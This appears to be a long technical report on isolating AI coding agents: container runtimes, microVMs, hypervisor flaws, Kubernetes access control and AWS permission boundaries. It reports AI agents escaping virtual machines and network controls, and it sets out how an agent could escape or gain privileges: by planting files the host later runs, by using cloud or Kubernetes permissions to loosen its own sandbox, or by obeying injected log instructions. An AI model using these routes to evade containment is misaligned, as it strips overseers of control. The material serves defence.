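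Sysbox is a container runtime that the company Nestybox derived from runc in 2019. Docker bought Nestybox in 2022 and now uses Sysbox for Enhanced Container Isolation, an option in the business version of Docker Desktop. A free version is also available, with best-effort support from the Sysbox project.

According to Docker's *Enhanced Container Isolation*, Sysbox puts each container in a user namespace with its own range of user IDs, so root in each container maps to a different unprivileged user outside it.

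Most system calls go straight from the container to the host's kernel, which applies that unprivileged user's permissions. Sysbox intercepts only a few, such as those for mounting and unmounting (Sysbox, 2026). When the inner engine mounts /proc for a new database container, the host's kernel pauses the request and passes it to a Sysbox program that runs as root outside the container. That program gives the database container Sysbox's imitation of /proc instead of the kernel's original. If a process then reads the system's uptime, Sysbox supplies the container's uptime instead of the machine's. Sysbox also stops the container from unmounting the imitation, since that would uncover the original. For several kernel settings that normally apply to the whole machine, Sysbox keeps a separate value for each container.

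An unmodified Docker engine can therefore run as though it had root. The inner root user can start containers, configure their network and mount file systems within its own directory tree. It can't load kernel modules or make a read-only shared directory writable. Even CAP_SYS_ADMIN doesn't allow the latter, because Sysbox checks the request. These limits also apply to a privileged inner container, since it is still inside the outer one.

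Sysbox still relies on the host's kernel for nearly everything. Edera's *Sysbox Increases Kernel Attack Surface By 267 Percent* repeats the company's test of 40 kernel operations on a single machine. An ordinary Docker container could reach 9 of them and a Sysbox container 33. Sysbox blocked seven operations that a privileged container could reach, including loading small programs into the kernel. Any system that lets Docker mount file systems and build networks on the host's kernel has to expose much of the kernel code behind these operations. The Sysbox project itself rates its isolation below that of virtual machines and gVisor.

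According to Sysbox's list of limitations, its containers can't create device files, which some private-network software does, or run an NFS file server. Most host devices are unusable unless their permissions give every user access, and Sysbox can't run inside Sysbox. Builds for other processor types are also listed as failing, but Sysbox's *Release v0.6.7* added support for the missing feature on Linux 6.7 and later. Creating a nested user namespace with a fresh /proc is listed as failing too, which could stop some rootless builders. Edera created user namespaces 32 levels deep in version 0.7.0, so nesting works, but that test doesn't show whether a fresh /proc works.

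### How gVisor runs Docker

gVisor answers a container's system calls with the Sentry, a program that reimplements much of Linux. In an example from gVisor's documentation, a process requests its own process number. gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry looks up the answer in its own table without involving the host's kernel. If a process has to wait for data from another, the Sentry may make its own system call to the host in order to wait. The Gofer, a second program with slightly more privilege, handles requests that the Sentry isn't allowed to carry out.

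gVisor never passes a container's call through unchanged, so a kernel feature that the Sentry lacks doesn't work. The Sentry also has its own user namespace and a strict system-call filter, which limit what an attacker can do after taking it over.

Docker can run inside this sandbox, even with privileged containers, because root inside it controls the Sentry's version of Linux. gVisor's instructions list 17 Linux capabilities for the outer container, including CAP_SYS_ADMIN and CAP_NET_ADMIN. These take effect within the Sentry but give the container no power over the host's kernel.

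According to the documentation, Docker versions 27 to 29 can run inside the sandbox, but all three need permission to use raw network sockets. Versions 28 and 29 must also be able to write packets directly, and the project warns that this lets code in the sandbox craft arbitrary packets. An administrator should therefore use controls outside the sandbox to limit what it can reach on the network. Version 29 also needs either in-memory storage or Docker's older storage method.

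Docker must also run with its firewall management off, so inner containers can't publish ports in the usual way. They can share the sandbox's network instead, but then two databases can't use the same port. A test suite that expects Docker to publish its database's port may need changes.

gVisor's *Applications* lists other gaps. The sandbox can't mount a disk formatted with a common Linux file system, although the host can mount it and share the files. It can't run hardware-assisted virtual machines or use most special devices, apart from NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Memory and processor limits on individual inner containers have no effect, so a runaway test can starve the database beside it. A limit on the whole sandbox still protects the host. An agent can't test a Linux kernel module there either, because the Sentry isn't a Linux kernel.

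Running a container engine inside the sandbox also conflicts with the usual advice for gVisor. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a Kubernetes sandbox for agent-generated code that uses gVisor, runs as an ordinary user, makes the container's main file system read-only and drops every Linux capability. These settings are sensible for running a script, but Docker could not start under them. An administrator who relaxes them for Docker gives up a layer of defence inside the sandbox and relies more heavily on the Sentry.

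### What nesting costs in speed

There are few measurements of how fast either system builds images. The Sysbox project says its performance is similar to runc's, though network traffic for inner containers is slightly slower. Docker's *Enhanced Container Isolation FAQs* says Sysbox has minimal effect on performance except in containers that mount and unmount file systems often, because it inspects those system calls. That exception matters here because an engine mounts several file systems for each container it starts. KubeOpenCode puts the overhead at 5 to 10% for Sysbox and 10 to 15% for rootless Docker, but doesn't specify a workload or test.

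The most relevant evidence for gVisor is still Anthropic's finding that its slowdown is worst when a program opens and closes many files. A whole build also spends time on downloads and computation, so its total slowdown could be far smaller. A team would have to time its own build to find out.

Sysbox's *Release v0.7.1* fixed a bug that could make Sysbox freeze when many inner containers started and stopped at once, as they do during a large set of integration tests.

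### The published flaws

Sysbox inherited flaws from runc's code. *Release v0.7.0* of Sysbox adopted runc's fixes for the three flaws of November 2025. User namespaces weren't enough protection against the flaw that redirected the runtime's writes, because Sysbox runs as root on the host.

Flaws in the host's kernel also affect Sysbox. Edera quotes the project's warning that one such flaw, CVE-2022-0185, "can negate the extra isolation" of Sysbox containers.

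Docker's advisories show that Docker Desktop can fail even if Sysbox doesn't. Enhanced Container Isolation normally keeps the Docker socket out of containers, but an administrator can make exceptions for trusted images and restrict the commands they send. One version of Docker Desktop ignored those restrictions. But Docker says Enhanced Container Isolation reduced the impact of the 2024 runc flaw for people who ran malicious images.

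gVisor's developers publish a security record of serious flaws in Linux and related software. Its yearly counts add up to 109 flaws from 2016 to 2026, and it classes 105 as ones that gVisor blocked. The 2026 entries include attacks on the kernel's cryptographic interface, the part where Copy Fail was. Three others needed patches. In one, gVisor prepared a container's files in much the same unsafe way as runc, and the other two involved graphics processors. The last was a processor flaw that gVisor can't fix. The developers chose the entries, mainly from Google's Kubernetes bulletins, so the record is good evidence that gVisor keeps Linux flaws out of reach but says little about flaws in the Sentry.

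gVisor has had a few of its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) describes one that let ordinary users read or change restricted files, because a gVisor process briefly ran with permissions like root's. releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor CVE History* includes another in the code that keeps track of mounts. Root in the sandbox could use it to crash the sandbox if it had permission to mount, which an inner Docker engine needs.

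| System | Class of flaw | What it exposed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysbox | Three unsafe writes to /proc, inherited from runc | Kernel control files | Sysbox 0.7.0 |
| Sysbox | Kernel memory error (CVE-2022-0185) | The host's kernel | Newer Linux kernels |
| Docker's Sysbox-based isolation | Ignored settings (CVE-2025-10657) | Forbidden Docker commands | Docker Desktop 4.47.0 |
| gVisor | Wrong file permissions (CVE-2025-2713) | Restricted files | Version 20240325.0 |
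| gVisor | Counting error in mount tracking | A crash of the sandbox | A later code update |

A short list of flaws may mean that the code is sound or that few people have examined it. gVisor's list deserves more weight because Google and DigitalOcean run their customers' code in gVisor, which gives researchers and attackers a reason to study it. Most of Sysbox's listed flaws come from research on runc and Linux, so they are little evidence about the code that Sysbox adds. That code deserves scrutiny because it runs as root on the host and handles requests from an untrusted root user. In the study by Reeves and colleagues, the two exploits that still worked against user namespaces relied on programs that did the same.

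### Sandboxes that need no added privilege

An agent that doesn't have to start containers may need only a much lighter sandbox. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program restrict itself and everything it starts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock with seccomp in a sandbox that needs neither root nor container images.

Sandlock has fixed rules for which directories a command can read or change and which network ports it can use. A supervising program makes decisions that depend on the request, such as whether a command may contact a particular server. It can also hold file changes until the user accepts or discards them. A developer can split a task so that one command reads private data without network access and passes only its output to another command that has network access.

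Sandlock allowed and blocked what its rules required in Wang and Zheng's ten checks. Python, Node, make and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and 44 times as long in Docker. Redis, an in-memory database, ran as fast in Sandlock as without a sandbox, and at about 76% of that speed in Docker. Sandlock was slower for small network messages that the supervisor had to check. A round trip took 55 microseconds, compared with 20 outside the sandbox and 19 in Docker. None of these tests measured a build with many files.

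Sandlock can't supply an inner container engine, because it works by removing permissions and an engine needs more of them. It provides no images, namespaces or virtual networks, and the kernel doesn't let a process mount anything once Landlock restricts its file access.

Sandlock also leaves the host's kernel exposed. gVisor's documentation describes programs under this kind of restriction as "only one system call away from host compromise". Wang and Zheng don't claim that Sandlock can withstand kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers.

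### Why the outer boundary decides

The agent controls the inner engine, so it can start a privileged inner container at any time. Inner containers are still useful for testing, because they keep the web service and its database separate and pin their versions. But they don't protect anything from the agent. For example, the agent can access a registry login that the inner engine uses.

If the inner root is untrusted, the inner boundary is only as strong as the outer one. With Sysbox, the outer boundary is the host's kernel and Sysbox's own programs, and one kernel flaw may be enough to get through it. With gVisor, the outer boundary is the Sentry, backed by the restrictions on the Sentry itself. gVisor is the better choice for an agent that may run hostile code, if its networking limits and slower file access are acceptable. Sysbox suits projects where Docker must behave normally and the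 main concern is an agent's mistakes.

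## Does a virtual machine with its own container engine solve the problem?

A virtual machine avoids the compromises of Sysbox and gVisor by giving an agent its own complete Linux kernel, with an ordinary Docker engine running as root on it. The agent can also be root inside the machine, because the hypervisor protects the host even if nothing inside restrains the agent. This removes most of the difficulty in building images and running integration tests. But the agent still needs the project's files, some network access and often a few credentials, and the hypervisor can't protect what the developer passes into the machine.

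### One build in a private machine

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for coding agents, gives each agent a microVM with its own Docker engine. The agent runs as an ordinary user but can become root at any time. Docker relies on the hypervisor for isolation, not on the separation between the ordinary user and root.

Suppose the agent builds the earlier three-line Dockerfile, which starts from Debian, installs Python and copies in the project. The agent runs Docker's usual build command, which contacts an engine through a Docker socket, and both the engine and the socket are inside the microVM. The engine requests the Debian image from a registry through a proxy on the host, which checks the destination against the network policy. The engine then unpacks the image's layers on the microVM's disk and gives each file its recorded owner, which it can do because it is root there. It mounts an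 overlay and runs Debian's package manager, and the microVM's kernel handles all the system calls. The engine then copies in the project and stores the finished image on the same disk. If the agent then uses Docker Compose to start the service and its database, both containers run in the microVM beside the agent.

The build command, the mount requests and the package manager's scripts never reach the host's kernel or its Docker engine. The host supplies only memory, processor time, disk space and a filtered network connection. The agent can't list or stop the developer's other containers, because a different engine runs them. If the agent starts a privileged container, that container gains power over the microVM's kernel, but the agent already had that power.

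The separation has drawbacks. The private engine can't use images that the host's engine has downloaded, so it has to download them again. The finished image stays in the microVM until somebody publishes it or saves it as a file. Restarting the sandbox keeps the image, but deleting the sandbox removes it along with everything else on the microVM's disk.

A Docker article justifies the design by quoting the company's documentation, which warns that containers "can't safely isolate something that needs its own Docker daemon" (its own engine). The warning is fair for ordinary containers but too broad when applied to gVisor.

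### Firecracker, Kata Containers and SideKernel

Amazon developed Firecracker to run many customers' code on the same servers. It works only on Linux hosts and uses KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. According to Prasakis, the commercial agent sandboxes E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use it. Firecracker starts the guest's first program in under 125 milliseconds, but starting a Docker engine or an agent takes additional time. Firecracker itself uses 5 MiB of extra memory, but the guest's kernel, the Docker engine and the containers need much more. Firecracker also can't share a host folder with the guest, so a developer has to copy the project in or attach it as a disk.

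Kata Containers makes virtual machines look like containers to Kubernetes. An administrator selects it in place of an ordinary runtime to start each pod in its own virtual machine, where a small program launches the containers. Kata can use several hypervisors, including Firecracker and the much larger QEMU, so its start-up time and memory use depend on that choice. An agent in a Kata pod is still in a container with the usual restrictions. To run Docker there, the administrator normally has to make that container privileged, which gives it power over the pod's kernel but not the host's. Container engines normally pass the host's devices to privileged containers, so the administrator also has to prevent that.

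SideKernel, which Prasakis presented in October 2026, is meant for one developer on one Mac. It uses the virtualization software built into macOS, a small Linux kernel from the Kata project and an Ubuntu file system. A program inside the microVM mounts the developer's current folder and notifies the host when the agent opens a network port. SideKernel then makes the port available on the Mac.

| System | Where it runs | Start-up time | Extra memory | How project files get in |
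|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Linux servers | Under 125 milliseconds | Under 5 MiB, excluding the guest's own use | Copied in or on an attached disk |
| Kata Containers | Kubernetes clusters | Depends on the hypervisor | Depends on the hypervisor | Storage volumes |
| Docker Sandboxes | Mac, Windows and Linux computers | Seconds | No published figure | Shared folder, private clone or neither |
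| SideKernel | Macs | No published figure | No published figure | Shared folder |

People sometimes cite Firecracker's figures when discussing microVMs in general, but Docker warns that they don't apply to its product, which uses its own hypervisor program.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with other microVM sandboxes for Macs in 23 tests of user-facing features, such as sharing files and saving installed packages. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three others each passed 12. Prasakis developed SideKernel and acknowledges that this may have biased the comparison. The tests don't measure security, and none builds an image or starts a container. SideKernel has had no formal security review. Its design is reasonable for a privileged agent, but Docker Sandboxes' container engine is better documented.

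Some tasks also cannot be done in a Linux microVM. Prasakis notes that SideKernel is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications because the agent is no longer using macOS.

### What still crosses the boundary

By default, Docker Sandboxes shares the current folder with the microVM. The agent can read and change everything in the folder, and its changes appear on the host immediately. SideKernel does the same. Prasakis accepts the risk that an agent may destroy the folder's contents, reasoning that developers already expect an agent to work there. Docker also warns that if a file in the shared folder has a hard link (another name for the same file) elsewhere on the host, the agent's changes affect it there too.

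Docker's network proxy, not the hypervisor, controls where the agent's connections go. The proxy handles all ordinary web and download traffic, while the sandbox blocks most other kinds by default and applies the same policy to name lookups. AISI tested seven models in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, but deliberately left the internet open to see what the models could do. A strong virtual machine with an open network still lets an agent send out the project's source code or attack other people's computers. Network controls can also fail independently of the virtual machine, as they did in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, when an agent exploited a series of flaws to reach the internet.

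Docker's proxy can add the agent's model-service password to requests, so the password never enters the microVM. A program on the host called an SSH agent, which is not an AI agent, normally holds the keys a developer uses to log in to servers. Docker Sandboxes forwards access to this program by default. The private keys stay on the host, but any process in the microVM can use the program to log in to servers or sign data. A malicious installation script therefore couldn't steal a key, but while the sandbox was running it could use one on any server that the network policy allowed, making the SSH agent a confused deputy. A developer whose task doesn't need those keys should turn forwarding off.

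Tool servers can still give an agent access to the host's Docker engine. These programs provide extra functions, such as searching a bug tracker, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Docker's MCP gateway runs locally installed servers on the host, outside the microVM, so any container they start uses the host's engine. That may be harmless if the server always starts the same container with the same options, but if the agent can choose the options, it could gain the control over the host that the private engine was supposed to prevent.

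Smaller channels to the host also need care. Programs in a Docker sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard, although they can't read its existing contents, so Docker advises checking the clipboard before pasting. A project can also include a sandbox environment file with commands that run on the host with the developer's permissions. Docker shows these commands and asks for approval first, which helps only if the developer reads them. SideKernel forwards ports automatically, so a malicious agent could offer a harmful service on the Mac. Prasakis lists this as an accepted risk.

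### Project files that the host runs later

A shared folder creates a more serious problem than lost work, because developers' tools run commands from some project files. An editor may run a task when a project opens, and Git may run a script, called a hook, when the developer makes a commit. An agent that can write those files can get its own code to run on the host without leaving its sandbox.

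Cohen and colleagues at Pillar found four cases of this in coding tools in 2026. In each, the agent changed only files it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox then trusted them.

| Product | What the outside program trusted | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A copy of Python stored in the project | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings stored in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
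| Cursor | A file listing commands to run at certain moments | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Antigravity, Google's code editor | A file of tasks for the editor | Accepted as valid, but rated difficult to exploit |

These products used sandboxes enforced by the operating system, not microVMs. But a microVM with a writable shared folder has the same weakness, because tools on the host read files that the agent can change. Even if the hypervisor works perfectly, the agent's commands can still run on the host later, with the developer's full permissions.

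Cohen and colleagues want tools to record which files an agent wrote, to require approval before an agent changes anything that the host runs automatically, and to apply the agent's restrictions to helper programs. Recording the files could make the other measures practical, since an editor can't apply extra checks to an agent's files unless it can identify them. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor in the sandbox, along with its hooks and the scripts that start its tool servers. This closes most of these routes on the developer's machine, but the developer then has to do everyday work in the sandbox too.

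Docker advises developers to treat changed files as they would those from an untrusted contributor and review them before committing, building or opening the project. Hooks need a separate check because Git's usual list of changes doesn't include them. The advice is sound, but following it means inspecting a growing number of obscure files after every session.

### Working on a private clone

Docker's stronger answer is clone mode, which gives the microVM the developer's repository as a read-only folder. Even as root in the microVM, the agent can't change the original files. It edits and commits in a clone, a private copy that the microVM makes on its own disk. When the agent has finished, the developer fetches its commits into the host's repository and decides which to merge.

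Clone mode protects well against dangerous Git hooks and Git settings, because fetching commits doesn't copy them. It only delays the danger from files that are part of the project, such as build scripts, editor tasks and the instructions for automated test services. These can arrive in an ordinary commit, and they take effect once the developer merges them and runs the relevant tool. However, the developer now has one clear point at which to review them, and nothing changes on the host before then.

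The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including files that Git is set to ignore, such as the `.env` files in which many projects keep passwords for databases and web services. It can also read old commits, which may contain passwords that somebody committed and later deleted. Docker says that credentials in the repository's own Git settings stay on the host, but it also says that the agent can read every file under the repository's main folder, where those settings are normally stored. The safer reading is that the clone doesn't adopt the settings, but an agent could still read them.

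Docker recommends keeping secrets outside the project folder. A developer can also create a sandbox with no shared project and have the agent download the repository from a server. The agent gets only what people have committed, although downloading a private repository requires a credential. Clone mode is the better default for an agent that may be reading hostile text, if the network policy is narrow enough to make stolen files hard to send anywhere.

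### Virtual machines inside virtual machines

A private Docker engine can run inside a microVM without nested virtualization, because containers need only a kernel and the microVM already has one. Nested virtualization becomes necessary when the agent has to start virtual machines of its own, for example to run an Android emulator or test Firecracker, or when a company runs microVM sandboxes on a rented virtual machine.

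On ordinary PC and server processors, the virtualization features are designed for a single hypervisor, so the outer hypervisor keeps control of them and emulates them for the inner one. When the inner hypervisor tries to start a machine, the outer one combines the requested configuration with its own restrictions and gives the result to the processor. An address in the innermost machine refers to memory in the middle machine, which in turn corresponds to memory on the real computer, so the outer hypervisor usually maintains a table that combines the two mappings. Whenever the innermost machine does something that a hypervisor must handle, the processor returns to the outer hypervisor, which either handles the event or passes it to the inner one. One such event can cause several more, so programs that use disks or networks heavily tend to slow down more than those that mainly compute.

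Nesting gives an agent more code to attack. Without it, the hypervisor can refuse any attempt by the guest to use the processor's virtualization features, but a hypervisor that supports nesting has to interpret long and complicated descriptions written by software that the agent may control. KVM had a flaw in this code on AMD processors, CVE-2021-29657, that could let a guest interfere with protected settings of the host's processor. Linux 5.11.12 fixed it in 2021. An administrator should offer nesting only to agents whose tasks require it.

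Nesting can also add protection when the sandbox runs on a rented machine. An agent that breaks out of the inner microVM reaches the rented machine, not the cloud provider's server. This helps if the rented machine holds nothing valuable, but it helps much less if the machine runs fifty other agents and stores their credentials.

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure support nested virtualization on some of their machine types. For many years, Amazon customers who wanted to run their own hypervisor had to rent a whole physical server, where the hypervisor uses the processor directly, without nesting. Apple supports nesting only on Macs with M3 or later chips. Teams can often avoid the need for nesting by renting a separate virtual machine for each agent, or by using gVisor, which doesn't need the processor's virtualization features.

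### Flaws in hypervisors

A virtual machine depends on several pieces of host software, and researchers have found flaws in each. On Linux, KVM handles the processor and memory from inside the host's kernel. An ordinary program such as QEMU or Firecracker imitates the disks and network cards, and other programs may provide network connections, share folders or prepare containers.

| Class of flaw | Example | What it exposed | Fix |
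|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated device | QEMU's floppy-disk controller (CVE-2015-3456) | The QEMU process on the host | QEMU updates in May 2015 |
| Link between guest and host | Firecracker memory error (CVE-2019-18960) | The Firecracker process on the host | Firecracker 0.18.1 and 0.19.1 |
| Software that prepares containers | Kata's handling of mounts (CVE-2020-2026) | Locations in the host's file system | Kata 1.10.5 and 1.11.1 |
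| Nested virtualization | KVM on AMD processors (CVE-2021-29657) | Protected settings of the host's processor | Linux 5.11.12 |
| Host's kernel | Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | The host's kernel | Kernel updates |
| Network library | libslirp (CVE-2026-9539) | The host program that handles the guest's traffic | Newer libslirp, but not in Debian 12 by late August 2026 |

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, August 2026) reports a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber got out of a KVM and QEMU virtual machine three times, two of them after Dinaburg had updated the host's software. The first "escape" crashed the host before the agent could read its target file. The host ran an older version of Debian with some protections against processor flaws turned off. The agent started outside the virtual machine and was instructed to break out of it.

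SandboxEscapeBench would have counted the first attempt as a failure because of the crash. The third is the most important because the agent used previously undisclosed flaws, and at least one in QEMU was still unpatched when the article appeared. Dinaburg concludes that nobody can now assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. The test supports that conclusion for a specialised hacking model with hours to work and no one trying to stop it. It doesn't give a rate of escape or show that a coding agent would try to escape while building a web service. But a developer who runs a very capable model on unfamiliar code has to allow for the possibility that hidden instructions will tell it to try.

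### Smaller hypervisors and faster updates

The floppy-disk flaw is a good argument for removing unused code from hypervisors. QEMU imitates a wide range of computers, including very old ones, and a virtual machine could be vulnerable to the flaw even if its owner had never given it a floppy drive. Firecracker leaves out nearly all such devices. In 2020 its developers reported that it had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than a million for QEMU.

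ITOps Times similarly argues for writing hypervisors in languages that prevent most memory errors. It says these errors cause more than half of the vulnerabilities in low-level systems. Firecracker is written in Rust, one of these languages, but it still had the memory error in the table because programmers can bypass Rust's protections where they need direct access to memory.

An older security standard from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions prefers hypervisors that run directly on the hardware to those that run on top of an ordinary operating system. Without a host operating system, there is less to attack and less to update. This is practical for a company's servers, but a developer's laptop needs an ordinary operating system anyway.

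GPT-5.6-Cyber made its third escape after Dinaburg had reduced QEMU's code to only the features the machine needed. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) adds that Firecracker provided "some containment" but that vulnerabilities remained. A small hypervisor is still preferable because finding each flaw takes an attacker time, but it doesn't replace other defences.

Fast updates would have prevented part of the Trail of Bits result. The second escape relied on flaws that libslirp's developers had already fixed but Debian 12 still shipped, and one of those fixes had no vulnerability number to alert anyone. Installing every update an operating system offers may therefore leave a hypervisor exposed to publicly known flaws. Teams that run highly capable agents should follow the releases of the hypervisor and the libraries it uses, instead of waiting for a distribution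 to package them.

### How much isolation official advice recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents in August 2026. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC recommends always running agents in a sandbox, with several layers of isolation because an agent may find a flaw or configuration mistake in any one of them. The advice also ranks ways of isolating agents, from running beside other workloads with no isolation to dedicated hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also wants organisations, where they can, to separate the agent from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model.

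NVIDIA recommends virtualization so that the sandbox and the host have different kernels. That is a sensible minimum for an agent that runs as root and controls a container engine. gVisor can meet much the same need where its compatibility gaps don't matter.

The NCSC ranks network access separately. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists four levels: unrestricted access, access to a list of approved destinations, access only to the model's own service, and no outside access, with the model running inside the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes with a restrictive policy is at the second level. SideKernel reaches the third when its network switch blocks everything except Anthropic's service, but it has no setting for the second, so a developer has to allow access to the whole internet to let a build download packages. An agent can build images at the third or fourth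 level only if someone has already put the base images and packages in its machine.

These measures are more than most developers need for routine work. In *Sandboxing and AI* (2026), a survey of the available tools, the security engineer akingscote suggests that a ready-made sandbox may be enough for a local coding agent, while tests of hacking ability require a whole system of controls. The engineer prefers to nest gVisor inside a closely monitored Kubernetes cluster. For tests of hacking ability, the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) tells organisations to rehearse an emergency shutdown, so that operators know they can isolate the systems.

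Even without a better hypervisor, a team can reduce the damage from an escape by running the virtual machine on a host with nothing valuable on it. Dinaburg was willing to run the Trail of Bits test partly because the computer held nothing particularly important. A developer's everyday laptop is a much worse host because it holds saved logins and private keys.

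## How can an agent manage the infrastructure that contains it?

A hypervisor can keep an agent from taking over the host, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending an ordinary web request to the cloud provider that runs the host. Suppose an agent works in a virtual machine and has a credential for the cloud account that owns the machine. If the credential is broad enough, the agent can open the firewall around its own machine, give the machine a more powerful role, or start another machine with no sandbox. The provider carries out these requests because the credential is valid, so the agent doesn't need to exploit a flaw or run commands outside the sandbox.

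Stronger kernel isolation therefore doesn't help. The credential's permissions still limit the agent, but only as long as the agent can't change them.

### Why creating a workload can mean controlling a node

In Kubernetes, a shared control plane manages a cluster of machines called nodes. Changes to the cluster normally go through the control plane's API server, which checks what each user or program may do. Programs identify themselves with service accounts. Administrators give these accounts roles, which list the actions an account may take on each type of object, such as reading secrets or creating pods. A role can apply to the whole cluster or to one namespace, which is a named group of objects. Kubernetes namespaces are unrelated to Linux namespaces, which restrict what a process can see.

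An agent that deploys a web service needs permission to create workloads, meaning pods or the objects that manage them. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains that this permission also gives access to other resources in the namespace. A pod can run under any service account in its namespace, so an agent that creates pods can use the permissions of all those accounts. It can also mount the namespace's secrets and storage in a pod. If nothing restricts the pod's settings, the agent can create a privileged pod and use it to gain access to the node. That node may be running other teams' services or the agent's own sandbox.

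Other permissions are also broader than their names suggest. Permission to list secrets includes access to their contents, and permission to create storage volumes can expose a node's file system. A seemingly read-only permission on the interface that manages a node's pods lets its holder run commands in every pod on that node, bypassing the cluster's audit log and admission checks.

Kubernetes normally prevents users from creating roles with more rights than they have. Three permissions let users get around this limit: one allows them to write more powerful roles, another to assign such roles, and the third to act as someone else. Members of one built-in administrators' group skip the role checks, and removing their roles doesn't restrict them, so an agent should never belong to that group.

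### Checking what the agent creates

An administrator can confine an agent's role to one namespace and exclude access to secrets and permission objects. But a role can't allow harmless pods while blocking privileged ones. Similarly, Podala Narasimha points out that a role that lets an agent change the number of running copies of a service also lets it reduce that number to zero.

Admission policies fill this gap by letting the API server refuse a request because of its contents, even after the request passes the role check. Kubernetes has built-in checks of this kind for pods, with three levels. The privileged level allows everything. The baseline level blocks known ways of gaining extra privileges, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards*, and the restricted level is stricter.

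Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* explains that an administrator chooses the security level by labeling the namespace. The label also determines whether Kubernetes rejects a pod that breaks the rules or only records or warns about it, so a strict level may not block any pods. Kubernetes enforces the level on pods, not on the objects that create them. It can therefore accept an agent's deployment and then reject all its pods, and an agent that checks only the first response may wrongly report success.

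Administrators can exempt certain users, namespaces or container runtimes, but an exemption turns off every check, including the one on sharing the node's directories. An administrator could let an agent run Docker by exempting only pods that each run in their own virtual machine, but would need another policy to prevent that sharing.

An agent that can edit its namespace's labels may be able to give itself a more permissive security level. Some network rules also depend on labels, so the same permission could let it reach services the administrator meant to block.

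Having the agent run in one cluster and manage another is a stronger limit, because taking over a node in the managed cluster doesn't give the agent control of its own sandbox or the policies that apply there. A second cluster costs more to run, and the separation fails if the agent has a cloud credential that can change both clusters. Within a single cluster, Kubernetes recommends at least keeping pods with powerful permissions on different nodes from untrusted pods.

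### A proposed design for agents on Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's reference architecture of October 2026 combines several of these limits. It assumes that an attacker has full control of the agent. The agent's pod has no network route to the API server, so the agent sends requests to a gateway, which checks the requested tool and the values to be passed to it. Approved requests go to tool servers, which hold the credentials. The API server then applies its own admission policy, which would still work if the agent stole a credential and bypassed the gateway.

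The sample policy forbids agents from changing workloads in the control plane's namespaces or in their own namespace, from deleting workloads, and from reducing a service to zero copies. The accompanying role rules deny agents access to permission objects. On managed clusters, a service account can also be linked to a role in the cloud account. Podala Narasimha wants the platform team, which runs the shared infrastructure, to control that link. Otherwise, an agent that can edit its own namespace might give itself more cloud permissions.

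But the sample policy is too narrow for its purpose. It covers only Deployments and StatefulSets, which manage long-running services, so other limits have to protect network rules and namespace labels. It protects the namespace named for agents, but the sample gateway and sandboxes are in different ones. It also applies only to service accounts in the agents' namespace, while the tool servers that contact the API server have accounts in other namespaces. The paper calls its samples illustrative and says that the full design should cover the tool servers' accounts too. If a team copied the sample unchanged, the policy would not protect the gateway that is supposed to restrain the agent.

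The architecture is only a proposal. Podala Narasimha works through four attacks on paper, including one in which a malicious log entry contains an instruction to shut down a shop's checkout service, and argues that three separate controls would each block the request. The paper reports no measurements and no tests by attackers. It suggests switching off the upper layers to see whether each lower one prevents the harm alone, a good experiment that would probably expose the gaps in the sample policy.

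### Roles that create other roles

In Amazon's cloud, AWS, a role is an identity that a person or program can take on temporarily to use its permissions. A new application often needs its own role, so an agent that sets up applications may need permission to create roles. Without another limit, the agent could create a role more powerful than its own and then use it. Permission to assign existing roles carries a similar risk, because the agent could give a powerful role to a server it controls and act through that server.

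A permissions boundary limits this. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, it sets the most that a user's or role's own policies can grant, but grants nothing itself. An organisation can also set a service control policy, which applies to every user and role in an account. For permissions that come from a role's own policy, the result is an intersection:

permitted actions = role's policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ organisation's policy

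If the role's policy allows an agent to manage servers, storage and users, the boundary allows only servers and storage, and the organisation allows everything except storage, the agent can manage only servers. An explicit denial in any of the three overrides permission from the others.

In an AWS example of delegation, an administrator named María wants an employee, Zhang, to create user accounts. Zhang's policy gives him full control over users and permissions, but his permissions boundary lets him create a user only if he attaches a particular boundary to that user. If he forgets, AWS refuses the request. He also can't edit that boundary or his own, or remove a boundary from anyone. An agent could do Zhang's job under the same restrictions.

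The example also has two limitations. Zhang can create a user with access to storage that he can't use himself, so, as AWS acknowledges, María is in effect trusting him with that storage. He can also reset the password of any user except María, so that he can help people who can't sign in. If the account had another administrator with no boundary, Zhang could take over that person's access. An organisation that gave this job to an agent would have to protect every identity more powerful than the agent's.

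Leaving a permission out of a boundary doesn't always block access. In AWS, some resources have their own access policies. If a stored password's policy grants access directly to a user, that user can read the password even though the boundary doesn't mention it. An explicit denial in the boundary prevents this, so an administrator should use one for anything an agent must never touch.

AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* describes a further way to limit role creation. Developers create roles only through CloudFormation, AWS's deployment service, which uses its own role. That role can manage only roles whose names start with a set prefix, and a boundary prevents developers from using the new roles to gain more privileges.

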